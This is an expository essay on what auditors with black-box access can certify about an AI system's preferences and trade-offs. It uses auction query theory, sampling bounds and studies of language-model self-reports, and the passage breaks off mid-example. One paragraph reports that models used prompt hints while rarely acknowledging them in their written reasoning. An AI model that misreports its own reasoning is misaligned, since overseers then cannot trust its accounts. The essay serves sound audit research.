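# What black-box access lets an auditor certify about an AI system's trade-offs and preferences

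## What can an auditor ask a black box, and what would a certificate say?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria set in advance. Many auditors can only send the system inputs and read its outputs, because the developer treats the internals as a trade secret or worries about privacy and security. These auditors may want to establish how the system handles trade-offs. For example, an assistant that writes code, reviews code for security holes and writes documentation will sometimes have too little time to do all three well. Users have good reason to ask which task suffers, and how much of one thing the system gives up for another.

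The theory of learning such facts by questioning alone owes much to research on auctions. An auctioneer who sells many items at once cannot see what a bidder would pay for each possible bundle, and has to ask. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) models the bidder as a function that gives every bundle a number, and studies how much an auctioneer can achieve with a limited number of questions. An auditor can use the same model with tasks in place of items, so that n tasks make 2^n bundles, including the empty one. A utility function gives each bundle a number, and the system chooses the bundle with the higher number. The theory assumes that a language model has such a function, but whether it does is an empirical question.

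### Black-box access

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define black-box access as only the ability to query a trained model on inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs. Examples include sending prompts to ChatGPT and reading the replies, or feeding job applications to a hiring algorithm and noting its ratings. The auditor doesn't see the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the intermediate results computed for each reply) or the training data. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, whereas having the weights as well would be like also being able to examine every component. Some auditors have intermediate access, such as to the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs before it produces one.

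Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. The same training data or architecture can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor who sees only those cannot say how the released system will act. With black-box access, the auditor can query the system itself, including about situations that have not yet arisen, and can reuse the same test after the developer changes the architecture. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is also enough, and Cen and Alur acknowledge that it does not reveal the developer's intentions.

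The strength of a black-box audit depends on more than the type of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as resources separate from access, and find that for some audit tasks more of one makes up for less of another. An audit's strength also depends on the kind of question the auditor asks.

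### Three tasks, eight bundles

Suppose a system can do coding (C), security review (S) and documentation (D). The table gives its value for every bundle of these tasks, next to the total an auditor would get by adding the tasks' separate values.

| Bundle | Value | Sum of separate values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| C and S | 6 | 9 |
| C and D | 7 | 7 |
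| S and D | 6 | 6 |
| C, S and D | 8 | 11 |

Documentation adds 2 to any bundle. Coding and security review interfere with each other, so any bundle that includes both is worth 3 less than the sum of its tasks' separate values. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) defines a utility function as additive if every bundle is worth the sum of its parts, submodular if a task never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller bundle contained in it, and supermodular if a task never adds less. The system in the table is submodular. For example, security review adds 4 on its own but only 1 when the bundle already includes coding.

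An auditor who asks only about single tasks gets the values 5, 4 and 2. A fully additive system would give the same three answers, with coding and security review worth 9 together. So would a system for which review makes code far more useful, with the pair worth 12. An auditor who adds the single-task values would name coding with security review as the best pair, but in the audited system the best pair is coding with documentation, and coding with security review ties for last. With n tasks, knowing the values of the single tasks and the empty bundle leaves 2^n − n − 1 other values unknown, which is 4 for three tasks and 1,048,555 for twenty.

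### Four kinds of question

In an output query, the auditor presents one bundle and gets back either a number or a response to score. The auditor might tell a language model, "You have a budget of 5,000 words of output; write this module and review it for security holes", and give the result a 6, or might ask, "On a scale from 0 to 10, how much is it worth to you to get both the coding and the security review done?" Blumrosen and Nisan call this a value query, in which the auctioneer names a bundle and the bidder reports its value.

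A comparison query names two bundles: "You can finish either the coding and the documentation, or the security review and the documentation. Which do you prefer?" The system in the table would pick coding and documentation, 7 against 6, but the auditor would learn only the order, not the size of the gap. Comparisons also can't establish ties. Under the definition in *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* (2026), an agent with equal values for two bundles may give either answer, so the questioner can never certify that the values are equal. Here, coding with security review and security review with documentation are both worth 6, but comparing them would not reveal that. Comparisons can take less effort to answer, though. *Effectiveness of Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions* calls them order queries and assumes that one takes a tenth as much effort as a value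 query. Under that assumption, with two agents and ten items, mixing the two kinds lowered the average elicitation effort from 361 to 324 in the paper's units.

With a choice query, the auditor sets prices or a budget and lets the system choose among all the bundles it could have. For example, the auditor might say, "Coding costs 3 credits, security review 3 and documentation 1. A credit you keep is worth one point. Which tasks do you take?" The system in the table takes coding and documentation, worth 7 − 4 = 3; no other bundle nets more than 2. The additive system with the same single-task values would take all three tasks, for 11 − 7 = 4. One choice query thus separates two systems that no number of questions about single tasks could tell apart. Auction theory calls this a demand query when the prices are subtracted from the value, and Blumrosen and Nisan remark that such queries capture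 a bidder's "revealed preferences". *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) assumes a fixed rule for ties and, for simplicity, that the reply includes the value of the chosen bundle, which a language model does not provide if it only names the tasks it would take.

The last kind is the general query, which is any question about the utility function that has a definite answer, such as "Is there a pair of tasks that you value less together than the two added up separately?" A truthful system with the values in the table would answer yes, and the auditor would know after one question that its utility function is not additive. This inference depends on the system being truthful. Blumrosen and Nisan explicitly assume complete control over the bidders' behaviour, so that every reply follows from the query and the bidder's valuation. A language model can print "yes" even if nothing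 like a utility function produced the answer. General queries are therefore most useful to an auditor for setting a limit on what can be learned. The other three kinds are special cases of them, so if an auditor cannot learn something from general queries within a given amount of communication, no mix of outputs, comparisons and choices will reveal it within that amount either.

### What the system achieves and what it would choose

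Before asking anything, an auditor has to decide which of two things the numbers in the table describe. They may measure how good the system's work is when tasks compete for its time. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) treats auditing this way, as measuring how well an agent would perform under its intended conditions of use. The numbers may instead describe what the system would pick if it had to leave something out.

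Contract theory, which studies how to pay someone whose effort one cannot observe, writes the two as separate functions. In the model that Feldman surveys, a project succeeds with probability f(S) if the agent carries out the set of actions S. The agent bears a cost c(S) and receives a payment α on success, so it picks the set that maximises α·f(S) − c(S). One of the survey's examples has three actions that add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chance of success, at costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If the payment is 0.6, the third action adds the most to the chance of success but brings the agent only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and costs 0.40, so the agent takes only the other two. The agent includes the third action only if the payment is at least 0.8. Someone who had measured f perfectly but did not know the costs would have expected the agent to take all three.

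Scored outputs therefore show how well a model performs, but not what it would choose. A model may earn a 7 for code with documentation and a 6 for code with a security review, and still spend its time on the review when nobody directs it. To certify what the model would choose, the auditor must either observe its choices or assume that the scores are also its utilities and state that assumption in the certificate. Feldman shows that the agent's best reply to a contract is the answer to a demand query in which each action's price is its cost divided by α, so choice queries are the natural tool. A number that the model reports about itself ("I would rate that a 6") is not evidence of performance or choice until the auditor has checked it against scored outputs or observed choices.

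### What a certificate can claim

A certificate is a claim about the system that follows from its answers, stated with the claim's assumptions, error and confidence. The most demanding kind is exact for every bundle of tasks. For three tasks, it requires eight output queries, or seven if the auditor assumes that doing none of the tasks has zero value. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier draft of their paper, Cen and Alur note that an auditor who can query every possible input of a deterministic system recovers its exact behaviour. Both conditions are hard to meet, because twenty tasks make 1,048,576 bundles, and a language model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question differently when asked again.

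An auditor who cannot cover every bundle can make a claim about most of them. The rule "add up the separate values" fails on two of the eight bundles in the table, so the auditor could certify it as right for 75% of them. The rule overshoots by 3 on each of those two, so the auditor could instead certify an average error of 0.75 if all eight bundles count equally. But if half the jobs in real use call for coding and security review together and the other half call for a single task, the rule fails on half the jobs and its average error doubles to 1.5, although the system has not changed. A share or an average has no meaning until the auditor states the distribution behind it. For agents that act over many steps, *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* adds that the tested situations must be ones the system can reach in use.

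An auditor who makes assumptions about the utility function can ask fewer queries. If the auditor assumes that the function is additive, three answers determine all eight values, and the certificate covers every bundle provided the assumption holds. It doesn't hold for the system in the table, so the certificate would be wrong. A weaker assumption gives a less precise result but holds for this system. If extra tasks never lower the value and the function is submodular, the single-task answers place the value of coding with security review between 5 and 9, and the true value is in that range. Cen and Alur describe the same tension for audits in general, where the assumed family must be broad enough to contain the real system but narrow enough for the auditor to draw a conclusion from the evidence.

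An auditor needs far fewer questions to prove that a system's values are not additive than to prove that they are. If the system values the empty bundle at 0, coding at 5, security review at 4 and the two together at 6 rather than 9, it is not additive, and no answer about an untested bundle could change that. These answers do not show how common such violations are. If the answers are noisy, the auditor also has to repeat the questions until chance can no longer explain the gap of 3.

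### Three hundred clean answers

Certificates about "all but a small share" usually rest on a short calculation. Suppose there are twenty tasks and the auditor has a rule, perhaps published by the developer, that predicts the value of every bundle of tasks. The auditor draws 300 bundles at random, asks the system for the value of each and finds no mismatch. If the rule were wrong on a share p of all bundles, the chance of 300 clean draws would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 4.9% when p is 1%, and it is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.994%. The auditor can therefore put the mismatch rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, which means that a rule wrong on 1% or more of bundles would pass this test at most one time in twenty.

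Statisticians simplify this calculation to the "rule of three", by which zero events in n trials give an upper bound of about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs. An auditor needs 299 prompts without a failure to bound the rate of harm at 1%, and about 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%. A model whose true rate of harm was 0.1% would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public test suite, 73.1% of the time. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation protocol recorded no false alarms across 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. The protocol passed because this was below the 20% tolerance set beforehand. The paper limits the claim to the sampling frame it used and offers no guarantee for kinds of component it had not seen.

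The same caution applies to bundles. One per cent of 1,048,576 bundles is about 10,500, and they may be concentrated in cases that matter. If coding and security review conflict whenever they appear together, a quarter of all bundles are affected, and 300 random draws will almost always include one. But if the conflict arises only when ten particular tasks appear together, it affects one bundle in 1,024, and 300 draws will miss every such bundle about 75% of the time. If a large customer orders those ten tasks every day, the certificate is correct but useless to that customer. The auditor's method must also be able to detect a mismatch. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on harms from medical treatments, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection was before they apply the rule of three.

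### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding between two claims on limited evidence. They write the requirement as a function g of the system, and the system complies if g is zero or less. For the certificate above, g would be the mismatch rate minus 1%. The auditor then needs evidence, a decision rule that turns the evidence into a verdict, a tolerance for how often the rule may wrongly reject its starting presumption, and a model, which is the set of assumptions about how the system and the sampling produced the evidence. In the example, the evidence is the 300 answers, the rule is "certify if there is no mismatch", the tolerance is 5%, and the model is independent random draws from all bundles.

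The verdict depends mostly on the starting presumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis and which Cen and Alur liken to a presumption in law. Suppose the auditor has asked about 100 bundles instead of 300 and again found no mismatch. If the auditor presumes compliance, the system passes because there is no evidence against it. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the same answers are not enough for a certificate, because a rule that is wrong on 1% of bundles would show no mismatch in 100 draws 37% of the time. A pass under a presumption of compliance is also weak evidence, since this kind of test can reject its presumption but never confirm it, and an auditor who asked no questions would pass every system.

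The presumption also affects how much data the developer will hand over. Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. City rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not name the null hypothesis. If the null is that the tool complies, the employer does best by releasing as little data as possible, since thin evidence seldom overturns a presumption. If the null is that the tool does not comply, the employer has to supply evidence that it does. The second null is the right one for a certificate about trade-offs, because the auditor gets the 1% bound by presuming that the rule fails on at least 1% of bundles and rejecting that presumption after 300 clean answers.

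Cen and Alur also warn about testing many properties at once. If each of twenty independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system that narrowly fails its requirement, a system that narrowly fails all twenty has about a 64% chance of getting at least one certificate it does not deserve. If an auditor chooses a new question after seeing the answers and reuses those answers to test it, the stated confidence no longer holds.

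## What does each kind of query reveal about trade-offs?

We can compare two kinds of query by checking whether the answers to one can be worked out from the answers to the other. Output queries reveal at least as much as comparisons if an auditor can work out the answer to any comparison from a few output queries. They reveal strictly more if it is also true that no number of comparisons is enough to work out the answer to an output query. These results assume that the system has a utility function and answers according to it, so they describe the most an auditor could learn from an ideal answerer.

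### Outputs against comparisons

An auditor can settle any comparison by making two output queries and comparing the values. *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* gives this as the reason why comparisons are the weaker kind of access. Comparisons can fail to distinguish an additive system from a non-additive one. Suppose the single tasks keep their values and documentation still adds 2 to any bundle, but coding with review is worth 12 instead of the additive 9. Both this system and the additive one rank all three tasks first, then coding with review, coding with documentation, review with documentation, the single tasks in order of value, and the empty bundle. The two systems therefore give the same answers to all 28 comparisons between the eight bundles.

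A ranking doesn't reveal exchange rates. An auditor who knows that the system prefers coding to documentation can't tell whether coding is worth slightly more or ten times as much. Some protocols for dividing goods fairly ask an agent whether one bundle is worth more than a given fraction of another, and *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* points out that plain comparisons can't answer that question.

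The auditor can recover the missing scale by offering a reward that comes in graded amounts. Suppose that each credit is worth one point on the original table's scale, and that no bundle is worth more than 10 points. The auditor asks whether the system would rather do coding and security review or receive 5 credits. The pair is worth 6 points, so the system picks the tasks. It picks the credits when offered 7.5 or 6.25, and the tasks when offered 5.625. After these four answers, the auditor knows that the pair's value lies between 5.625 and 6.25, and each further answer halves the interval. Ten answers narrow it to 1/1024 of the original range, or just under 0.01 points. Finding the values of all seven non-empty bundles this way takes 70 comparisons.

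This procedure, called bisection, needs a reward whose worth to the system doesn't depend on which tasks come with it. A language model has no obvious use for credits, so the auditor first has to find something the model will give up tasks to get. Bisection also can't recover from an early mistake. If the model wrongly takes the 5 credits in the first round, the final estimate will be between 0 and 5 regardless of its later answers. If each answer is independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time, so a careful auditor repeats the early questions.

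### Two comparisons that rule out every additive function

Comparisons don't show the size of a preference, but two of them are enough to refute additivity for the system in the table. It prefers security review to documentation (4 against 2), yet it prefers coding with documentation to coding with security review (7 against 6). No additive function u can explain both answers, because adding coding to both options would raise their values by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

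1. From the first answer, u(S) > u(D).
2. From the second answer, u(CD) > u(CS).
3. Because u is additive, the second line means that u(C) + u(D) > u(C) + u(S).
4. Subtracting u(C) from both sides leaves u(D) > u(S), which contradicts the first line.

The value of coding cancels out, so the contradiction arises no matter what numbers we assign to the three tasks. Output queries about single tasks could not have produced this contradiction, because an additive system can give the same answers.

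The comparisons also rule out more than the corresponding outputs do. An auditor who scores coding at 5, review at 4 and the pair at 6 might suspect the scoring scale, since a grader reluctant to give high marks could score the pair below 9 even if the underlying values were additive. The two comparisons don't depend on a scale, so no additive function will reproduce the system's ranking, however one stretches or compresses the values while keeping their order.

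The answer "I prefer review" shows only that u(S) is at least u(D), so an additive system that values review and documentation equally could give both answers. The auditor can rule out a tie by adding a small reward to the documentation option: "Would you rather do the security review, or the documentation and receive half a credit?" The system in the table still picks the review, 4 against 2.5, so it values review at least half a point more than documentation. Together with the second answer, this excludes every additive function.

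An auditor who finds no such reversal learns much less. The system that values coding with review at 12 isn't additive, but it never reverses a preference this way, because an additive system could have the same ranking. Plain comparisons are similarly limited in testing for submodularity, which also depends on the sizes of differences.

### Choices against outputs

Several choice queries with a price on each task can replace one output query. Blumrosen and Nisan find a bundle's value by adding marginal values, the amount each task adds to the tasks already included. To find the value of coding with security review, the auditor first sets the prices of review and documentation too high for the system to take them, and varies the price of coding. If all values are whole numbers from 0 to 15, four queries are enough. The system declines coding at 7.5 credits, takes it at 3.5, declines it at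 5.5 and takes it at 4.5, so coding is worth 5. The auditor then makes coding free and varies the price of review. The system declines review at 7.5, 3.5 and 1.5 and takes it at 0.5, so review adds 1. The pair is therefore worth 6, which took eight choice queries to learn instead of one output query.

Blumrosen and Nisan show that finding any bundle's value takes at most n × t such queries, where n is the number of tasks and t is the number of binary digits in a value. For twenty tasks and values up to 1,023, the maximum is 200 queries. An auditor who can set a separate price for every bundle needs only t queries, by pricing all other bundles too high to be chosen and bisecting on the price of the bundle in question. This is the same procedure as bisection against a graded reward.

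In the other direction, the number of questions can grow exponentially. Blumrosen and Nisan's proof uses a utility function with one exceptional bundle. Suppose there are twenty tasks, and every bundle is worth 2 points per task except one bundle of ten, which is worth 22 instead of 20. If the auditor charges 2.1 credits per task, the exceptional bundle costs 21 and leaves the system 1 point ahead. Every other non-empty bundle costs more than it is worth, so the system's answer to this one question identifies the exception. An auditor limited to output queries has to search the 184,756 bundles of ten tasks. In the worst case, the first 184,754 answers are all 20, and the auditor still can't tell which of the last two bundles is the exception.

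Some of this advantage comes from shifting work to the system, which has to find its best bundle among more than a million to answer the choice query. Blumrosen and Nisan put no limit on their bidders' computing power, but a language model may miss the exceptional bundle and decline everything. The theorem assumes that the system chooses its best bundle, so the auditor would then wrongly conclude that no exception exists. To set a price of 2.1, the auditor also has to know roughly what an ordinary task is worth.

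Blumrosen and Nisan note that a modest number of value queries can replace a demand query if the valuation has the substitutes property, which roughly means that the bidder never drops an item because other items have become more expensive. The three-task system has this property. At prices of 3 credits for coding, 3 for review and 1 for documentation, an auditor can work out the system's choice from outputs alone by repeatedly adding the task with the largest net gain. The auditor adds coding first, for a gain of 2, then documentation, for a gain of 1, and stops there because review would add 1 and cost 3. With twenty tasks, this method needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 outputs. The method fails for the function with the exceptional bundle, in which the task that completes the bundle adds 4 points instead of the usual 2.

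The table gives the number of questions needed to replace each kind of query with another. The last column assumes one price per task.

| What the auditor wants to know | From outputs | From plain comparisons | From choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a bundle | 1 | Impossible | At most n × t |
| Which of two bundles the system prefers | 2 | 1 | At most 2 × n × t |
| The best bundle at given prices | Can be exponential in n | Impossible | 1 |

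### General queries and the limit on any interface

A general query can ask anything, but a yes/no question has only two possible answers, so identifying a ranking takes a minimum number of questions. Eight bundles have 8! = 40,320 possible rankings without ties. Fifteen yes/no answers can form only 2^15 = 32,768 patterns, so some rankings would produce the same pattern and the auditor couldn't tell them apart. No method can therefore guarantee to identify the ranking with fewer than 16 yes/no questions. Comparisons match this minimum, because the merge insertion sorting method never needs more than 16 comparisons for eight items.

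The minimum number of questions falls if each question has more possible answers. Five choices among eight bundles give 8^5 = 32,768 answer patterns, fewer than the 40,320 possible rankings, so the auditor needs at least six. Assumptions about the system also lower the minimum. If adding a task never lowers a bundle's value, only 48 rankings remain possible, and the minimum for yes/no questions is six. For twenty tasks without any assumptions, the minimum is about 19.5 million yes/no questions, so an auditor who wants to predict choices on untested bundles has to settle for less than the full ranking.

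An auditor who relies on outputs and assumes nothing about the function has to ask about every bundle to confirm that the system is additive, since any bundle left out might be an exception. Narrower claims can need far fewer questions. Comparisons can't confirm additivity, because a system that isn't additive can rank bundles the same way as one that is. One truthful answer to a general query would settle whether the system is additive.

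Choice queries can also be much less efficient than general ones. Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, construct a problem in which two agents must divide m items. If the agents can send any message, they can find the best division with a number of bits proportional to m. An auctioneer who can ask only demand queries needs exponentially many of them to guarantee anything better than giving all the items to one agent.

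This weakness concerns finding the best division, not checking a proposed one. Blumrosen and Nisan cite an earlier result that if an adviser who knows all the valuations supplies the answer along with evidence for it, any procedure for checking that evidence can be turned into one that uses only demand queries with a price for each bundle. An auditor may be in a similar position when a developer publishes a detailed claim about its system. But a single such query may have to list a price for each of the 2^n bundles, and Blumrosen and Nisan show that the length of these lists can make the method require an exponential amount of communication.

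Checking a proposed answer can take more comparison queries than finding one. In *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026) study divisions of items in which removing a single item would end any agent's envy of another. For a fixed number of agents, they show how to find such a division with a number of comparisons that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Checking a proposed division can take a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items, even for two agents with identical additive preferences. If trade-offs behave the same way, an auditor who can only ask for comparisons may do better to work out their own claim than to check the developer's.

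### A model's account of its own preferences

If an auditor asks a model "Is your utility function additive?", the reply is only another output, not the answer to a general query. Researchers have started to measure how such self-reports relate to what models choose. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learns from example choices between pairs of objects with several attributes. The choices follow a fixed set of weights that the training text never states. The researchers then use the model's later choices to estimate the weights it actually uses. In separate conversations, they ask the model to state its weights as numbers, and they average the replies. They call the correlation between the estimated and reported weights faithfulness. A model that learned the wrong weights but reports them accurately therefore still scores well.

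*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment of this kind in which two models' reports correlated with their trained weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The models can't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and models without the training gave reports that were almost unrelated to them (0.10 and −0.01). Still, at a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) also tested preferences that no one had trained into the models. It had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean picking a cereal. The models' reports correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, and at 0.71 and 0.70 after the models were trained to report on themselves accurately.

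An auditor who wants to certify exchange rates has to compare the ratios between weights, because the weights implied by a model's choices can correlate perfectly with the weights it reports and still give different exchange rates. Suppose the model's choices give weights of 6, 4 and 2 to three attributes, while its report gives 16, 14 and 12. The correlation is exactly 1, but the first attribute counts three times as much as the last in the model's choices and only a third more in its report.

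It is also unclear why the reports are partly right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that the models may be retrieving a fact about their preferences that they stored during training, without monitoring how they decide. If so, a report could become outdated when later training changes the model's choices but not the stored fact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence on models' access to their own states as mixed. In one line of work it describes, researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

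An unreliable self-report can still save an auditor many queries if it contains a claim that is easy to check. In the example with twenty tasks, if the report correctly identifies the model's exceptional bundle, the auditor can confirm with one output query that the bundle is worth 22 and avoid up to 184,755 others. The auditor has no comparable shortcut for checking a report that no exceptional bundle exists. Self-reports are therefore more useful for finding violations than for certifying that there are none.

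People's descriptions of their own preferences have limits too. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent predicted people's choices under risk from either their stated preferences or their earlier choices. On average, the earlier choices led to better predictions, and two well-selected ones were enough to predict as well as the stated preferences did.

### How much the interface matters in practice

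The clearest measurement comes from *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), which audited the same systems with three levels of access. The systems were small neural networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The auditor had to decide whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points. After each query, the auditor updated a measure of how much better the answers so far fitted a violation than compliance. The audit stopped when this measure was high or low enough for a verdict, or after 4,000 queries.

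At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the network's yes/no decisions. The next level added a score between 0 and 1, and the highest showed the logit, the unbounded number that the network converts into the score. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs.

| Data and network | True gap (percentage points) | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey, larger network | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
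| California survey, smaller network | 8.9 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult dataset, larger network | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult dataset, smaller network | 17.1 | 215 | 114 | 75 |

Logits cut the number of queries by about two thirds or more on the California data, where the gap was closer to the limit. Scores barely helped there, but they roughly halved the number on the Adult data. Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,345 for the first figure in the table. With decisions only, a quarter of the runs for that network ended without a verdict, but none wrongly cleared it.

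The advantage did not carry over to a second fairness measure, which compares how often the network recognises actual high earners among men and among women. On the California data, both networks complied. Audits using decisions usually reached that verdict, as did audits using scores, which needed fewer than half as many queries. Audits using logits were mostly inconclusive. On the Adult data, where the true gaps were about 8 points, audits at all three levels of access were mostly inconclusive.

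Pitsiorlas and colleagues also warn that the audits with scores and logits compare the average score or logit of the two groups, which is only a proxy for the difference in decisions. Suppose a network approves everyone who scores above 0.5. If all men score 0.51 and all women 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but the network approves every man and no woman. If all men score 0.9 and all women 0.6, the average scores differ by 0.3, but the network approves everyone. Certifying the difference in scores therefore doesn't certify the difference in decisions, and the same applies to a model's numerical ratings and its choices.

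Hudson and Sandholm's *Effectiveness of Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions* measures how mixing two kinds of question affects an auctioneer's search for the best division of items among bidders with randomly generated valuations. With two bidders and ten items, there are 2,046 values to ask for. An auctioneer who asked for values at random needed almost all of them, while one who asked only about bundles that could still be part of the best division needed about 17%.

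The drop from 361 to 324 came from alternating these value queries with comparisons, each counted as a tenth of a value query. If the policy alternated throughout, it asked about 295 questions of each kind, so mixing would stop saving effort once a comparison took more than about 23% of the effort of a value query. For a language model, which may need about as much computation to compare two bundles as to rate one, the saving could disappear. Hudson and Sandholm also found that, however much effort each query takes, comparisons let the auctioneer rule out some divisions of the items without assuming that extra items never lower a bundle's value. Value queries save effort only under that assumption.

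Hudson and Sandholm also tested rough answers, in which a bidder gives an upper or lower bound on a value and tightens it only if the auctioneer asks. As the number of items grew, rough answers took a shrinking share of the effort that exact answers would have required. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) combined value queries with demand queries in an auction design based on machine learning. They report that the algorithm learned bidders' preferences significantly better when it used both kinds of query.

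With language models, the wording and layout of a question matter as well as its type. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated preferences (the principles it gives in reply to general prompts) from its revealed preferences (the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations). A comparison query can measure either one. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had models name one of two tasks and then carry it out, so that the choice had a consequence. Several of the 20 models were strongly biased by an option's position in the prompt, so the researchers randomised the order and estimated the bias separately.

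Position bias could easily produce a false refutation of additivity. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the auditor lists review before documentation in one question, then coding with documentation before coding with review in the next. The model's answers would rule out every additive function, even though they express no preference. The auditor should therefore ask each question in both orders and count only the answers that stay the same.

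Whether the model may decline to choose also affects the result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated values with their choices in concrete dilemmas. When the models could answer neutrally about their values, the researchers could exclude weak preferences, and the remaining ones matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better. But when the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, they often did, and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to about zero or below. An auditor who forces a choice every time will get a complete ranking even from a model that has no settled preference between many of the bundles.

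## How many queries predict choices on untested combinations?

An auditor who has tested some bundles can predict the system's choices among the rest only by assuming something about how the values are related.

### One bundle out of a million

Suppose a system handles twenty tasks, and the auditor has asked for the value of every bundle except one. Each of the 1,048,575 answers equals 2 points per task in the bundle. An additive system would give these answers, but so would a system that values the last bundle 2 points higher, and the auditor can't tell them apart without asking about that bundle too. Changing the order of the questions doesn't help, because whichever bundle is left until the end could be the exception. An exact audit of a system with n tasks by output queries therefore takes all 2^n queries. An auditor who asks about a random half of the bundles has a 50% chance of finding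 a single exception.

An auditor may need many queries even if the utility function is known to be submodular. Suppose one system gains 1 point for each of the first ten tasks it completes and nothing for any further task. A second system has the same values, except that one particular bundle of ten tasks is worth 9 points instead of 10. Both functions are submodular, and they differ only on that bundle. An auditor who knows that the system is of one of these two types, but not which bundle might be the exception, may have to check every bundle of ten tasks.

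### Limits on how tasks interact

An auditor needs far fewer queries if tasks interact only in small groups. If only pairs interact, the value of a bundle is the sum of its tasks' separate values plus one correction for each pair. In the three-task system from the first section, the correction is −3 for coding with security review and 0 for the other two pairs. An auditor who has asked about the three single tasks and the three pairs can work out that all three tasks together are worth 5 + 4 + 2 − 3 = 8, which is correct. Twenty tasks have 190 pairs, so the auditor needs 20 + 190 = 210 output queries. The table's figures for limited interactions also assume that the empty bundle is worth 0.

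| Assumption about twenty tasks | Output queries for an exact prediction of every bundle |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| Groups of up to three tasks interact | 1,350 |
| Only pairs interact | 210 |
| No tasks interact (additive) | 20 |

The certificate again depends on the assumption, so it should read "if no group of three or more tasks interacts, these values are right for every bundle". The 210 answers can't test that assumption, because a system with one exceptional bundle of ten tasks would give the same answers as an additive system.

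The condition doesn't have to hold if the auditor can accept a small error rate. The auditor still uses the assumption to make predictions, then checks them on 300 further bundles drawn at random. If all 300 match the system's answers, the predictions are wrong on at most about 1% of bundles, at the 95% confidence explained earlier, whether or not larger groups interact. This takes 510 queries in total.

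These counts also assume exact answers. Under the pairwise assumption, the value of all twenty tasks together equals the sum of the 190 pair values minus 18 times the sum of the single values, which multiplies any error in the single values by 18. If the answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a point, the prediction's error has a standard deviation of about 41 points, compared with about 2.2 points under the additive assumption. An auditor of a language model should therefore ask more than the minimum number of questions, include larger bundles, and fit the 210 numbers to all the answers together.

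### Predicting choices from past choices

Sometimes an auditor can't design the questions and has only a record of past choices. Suppose an agent receives a budget of computing time each day, the time each task takes varies from day to day, and a log shows how much of each task the agent did. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, ask how many such choices an observer needs to predict the agent's choices on new days. In their model, the agent can do any fraction of each task, and it picks the mix it values most within its budget. Each day's task times and budget come from a fixed distribution that the observer doesn't know. The aim is to predict, on all but a small share of new days, a mix as valuable to the agent as the one it actually chooses.

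A utility function that fits every past choice may still predict badly. Beigman and Vohra (2006), whose result Zadimoghaddam and Roth describe, proved that no finite number of observations is enough to predict well if the observer assumes only that more is never worse and that the utility function is concave, a form of diminishing returns. Concavity doesn't help because, by Afriat's theorem, any finite set of choices that fits some increasing utility function also fits a concave one. The proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of situations in which a family of functions can produce every pattern of clearly high and clearly low results. This dimension is infinite for this family, so there are always situations in which past choices don't help predict the next one.

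The result concerns the worst distribution of prices and budgets, so a particular system may be easier to predict. Beigman and Vohra also showed that a finite number of observations is enough if the utility functions satisfy a condition that limits jumps. An auditor who wants a guarantee for every distribution has to assume the system's utility function belongs to a narrower family of this kind.

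Zadimoghaddam and Roth start with linear utility functions, in which each unit of a task adds the same value no matter what else the agent does. Such an agent buys the tasks with the highest value per credit first and continues until its budget runs out. Suppose a unit of coding is worth 5 points and a unit of security review is worth 4, and the observer knows neither number.

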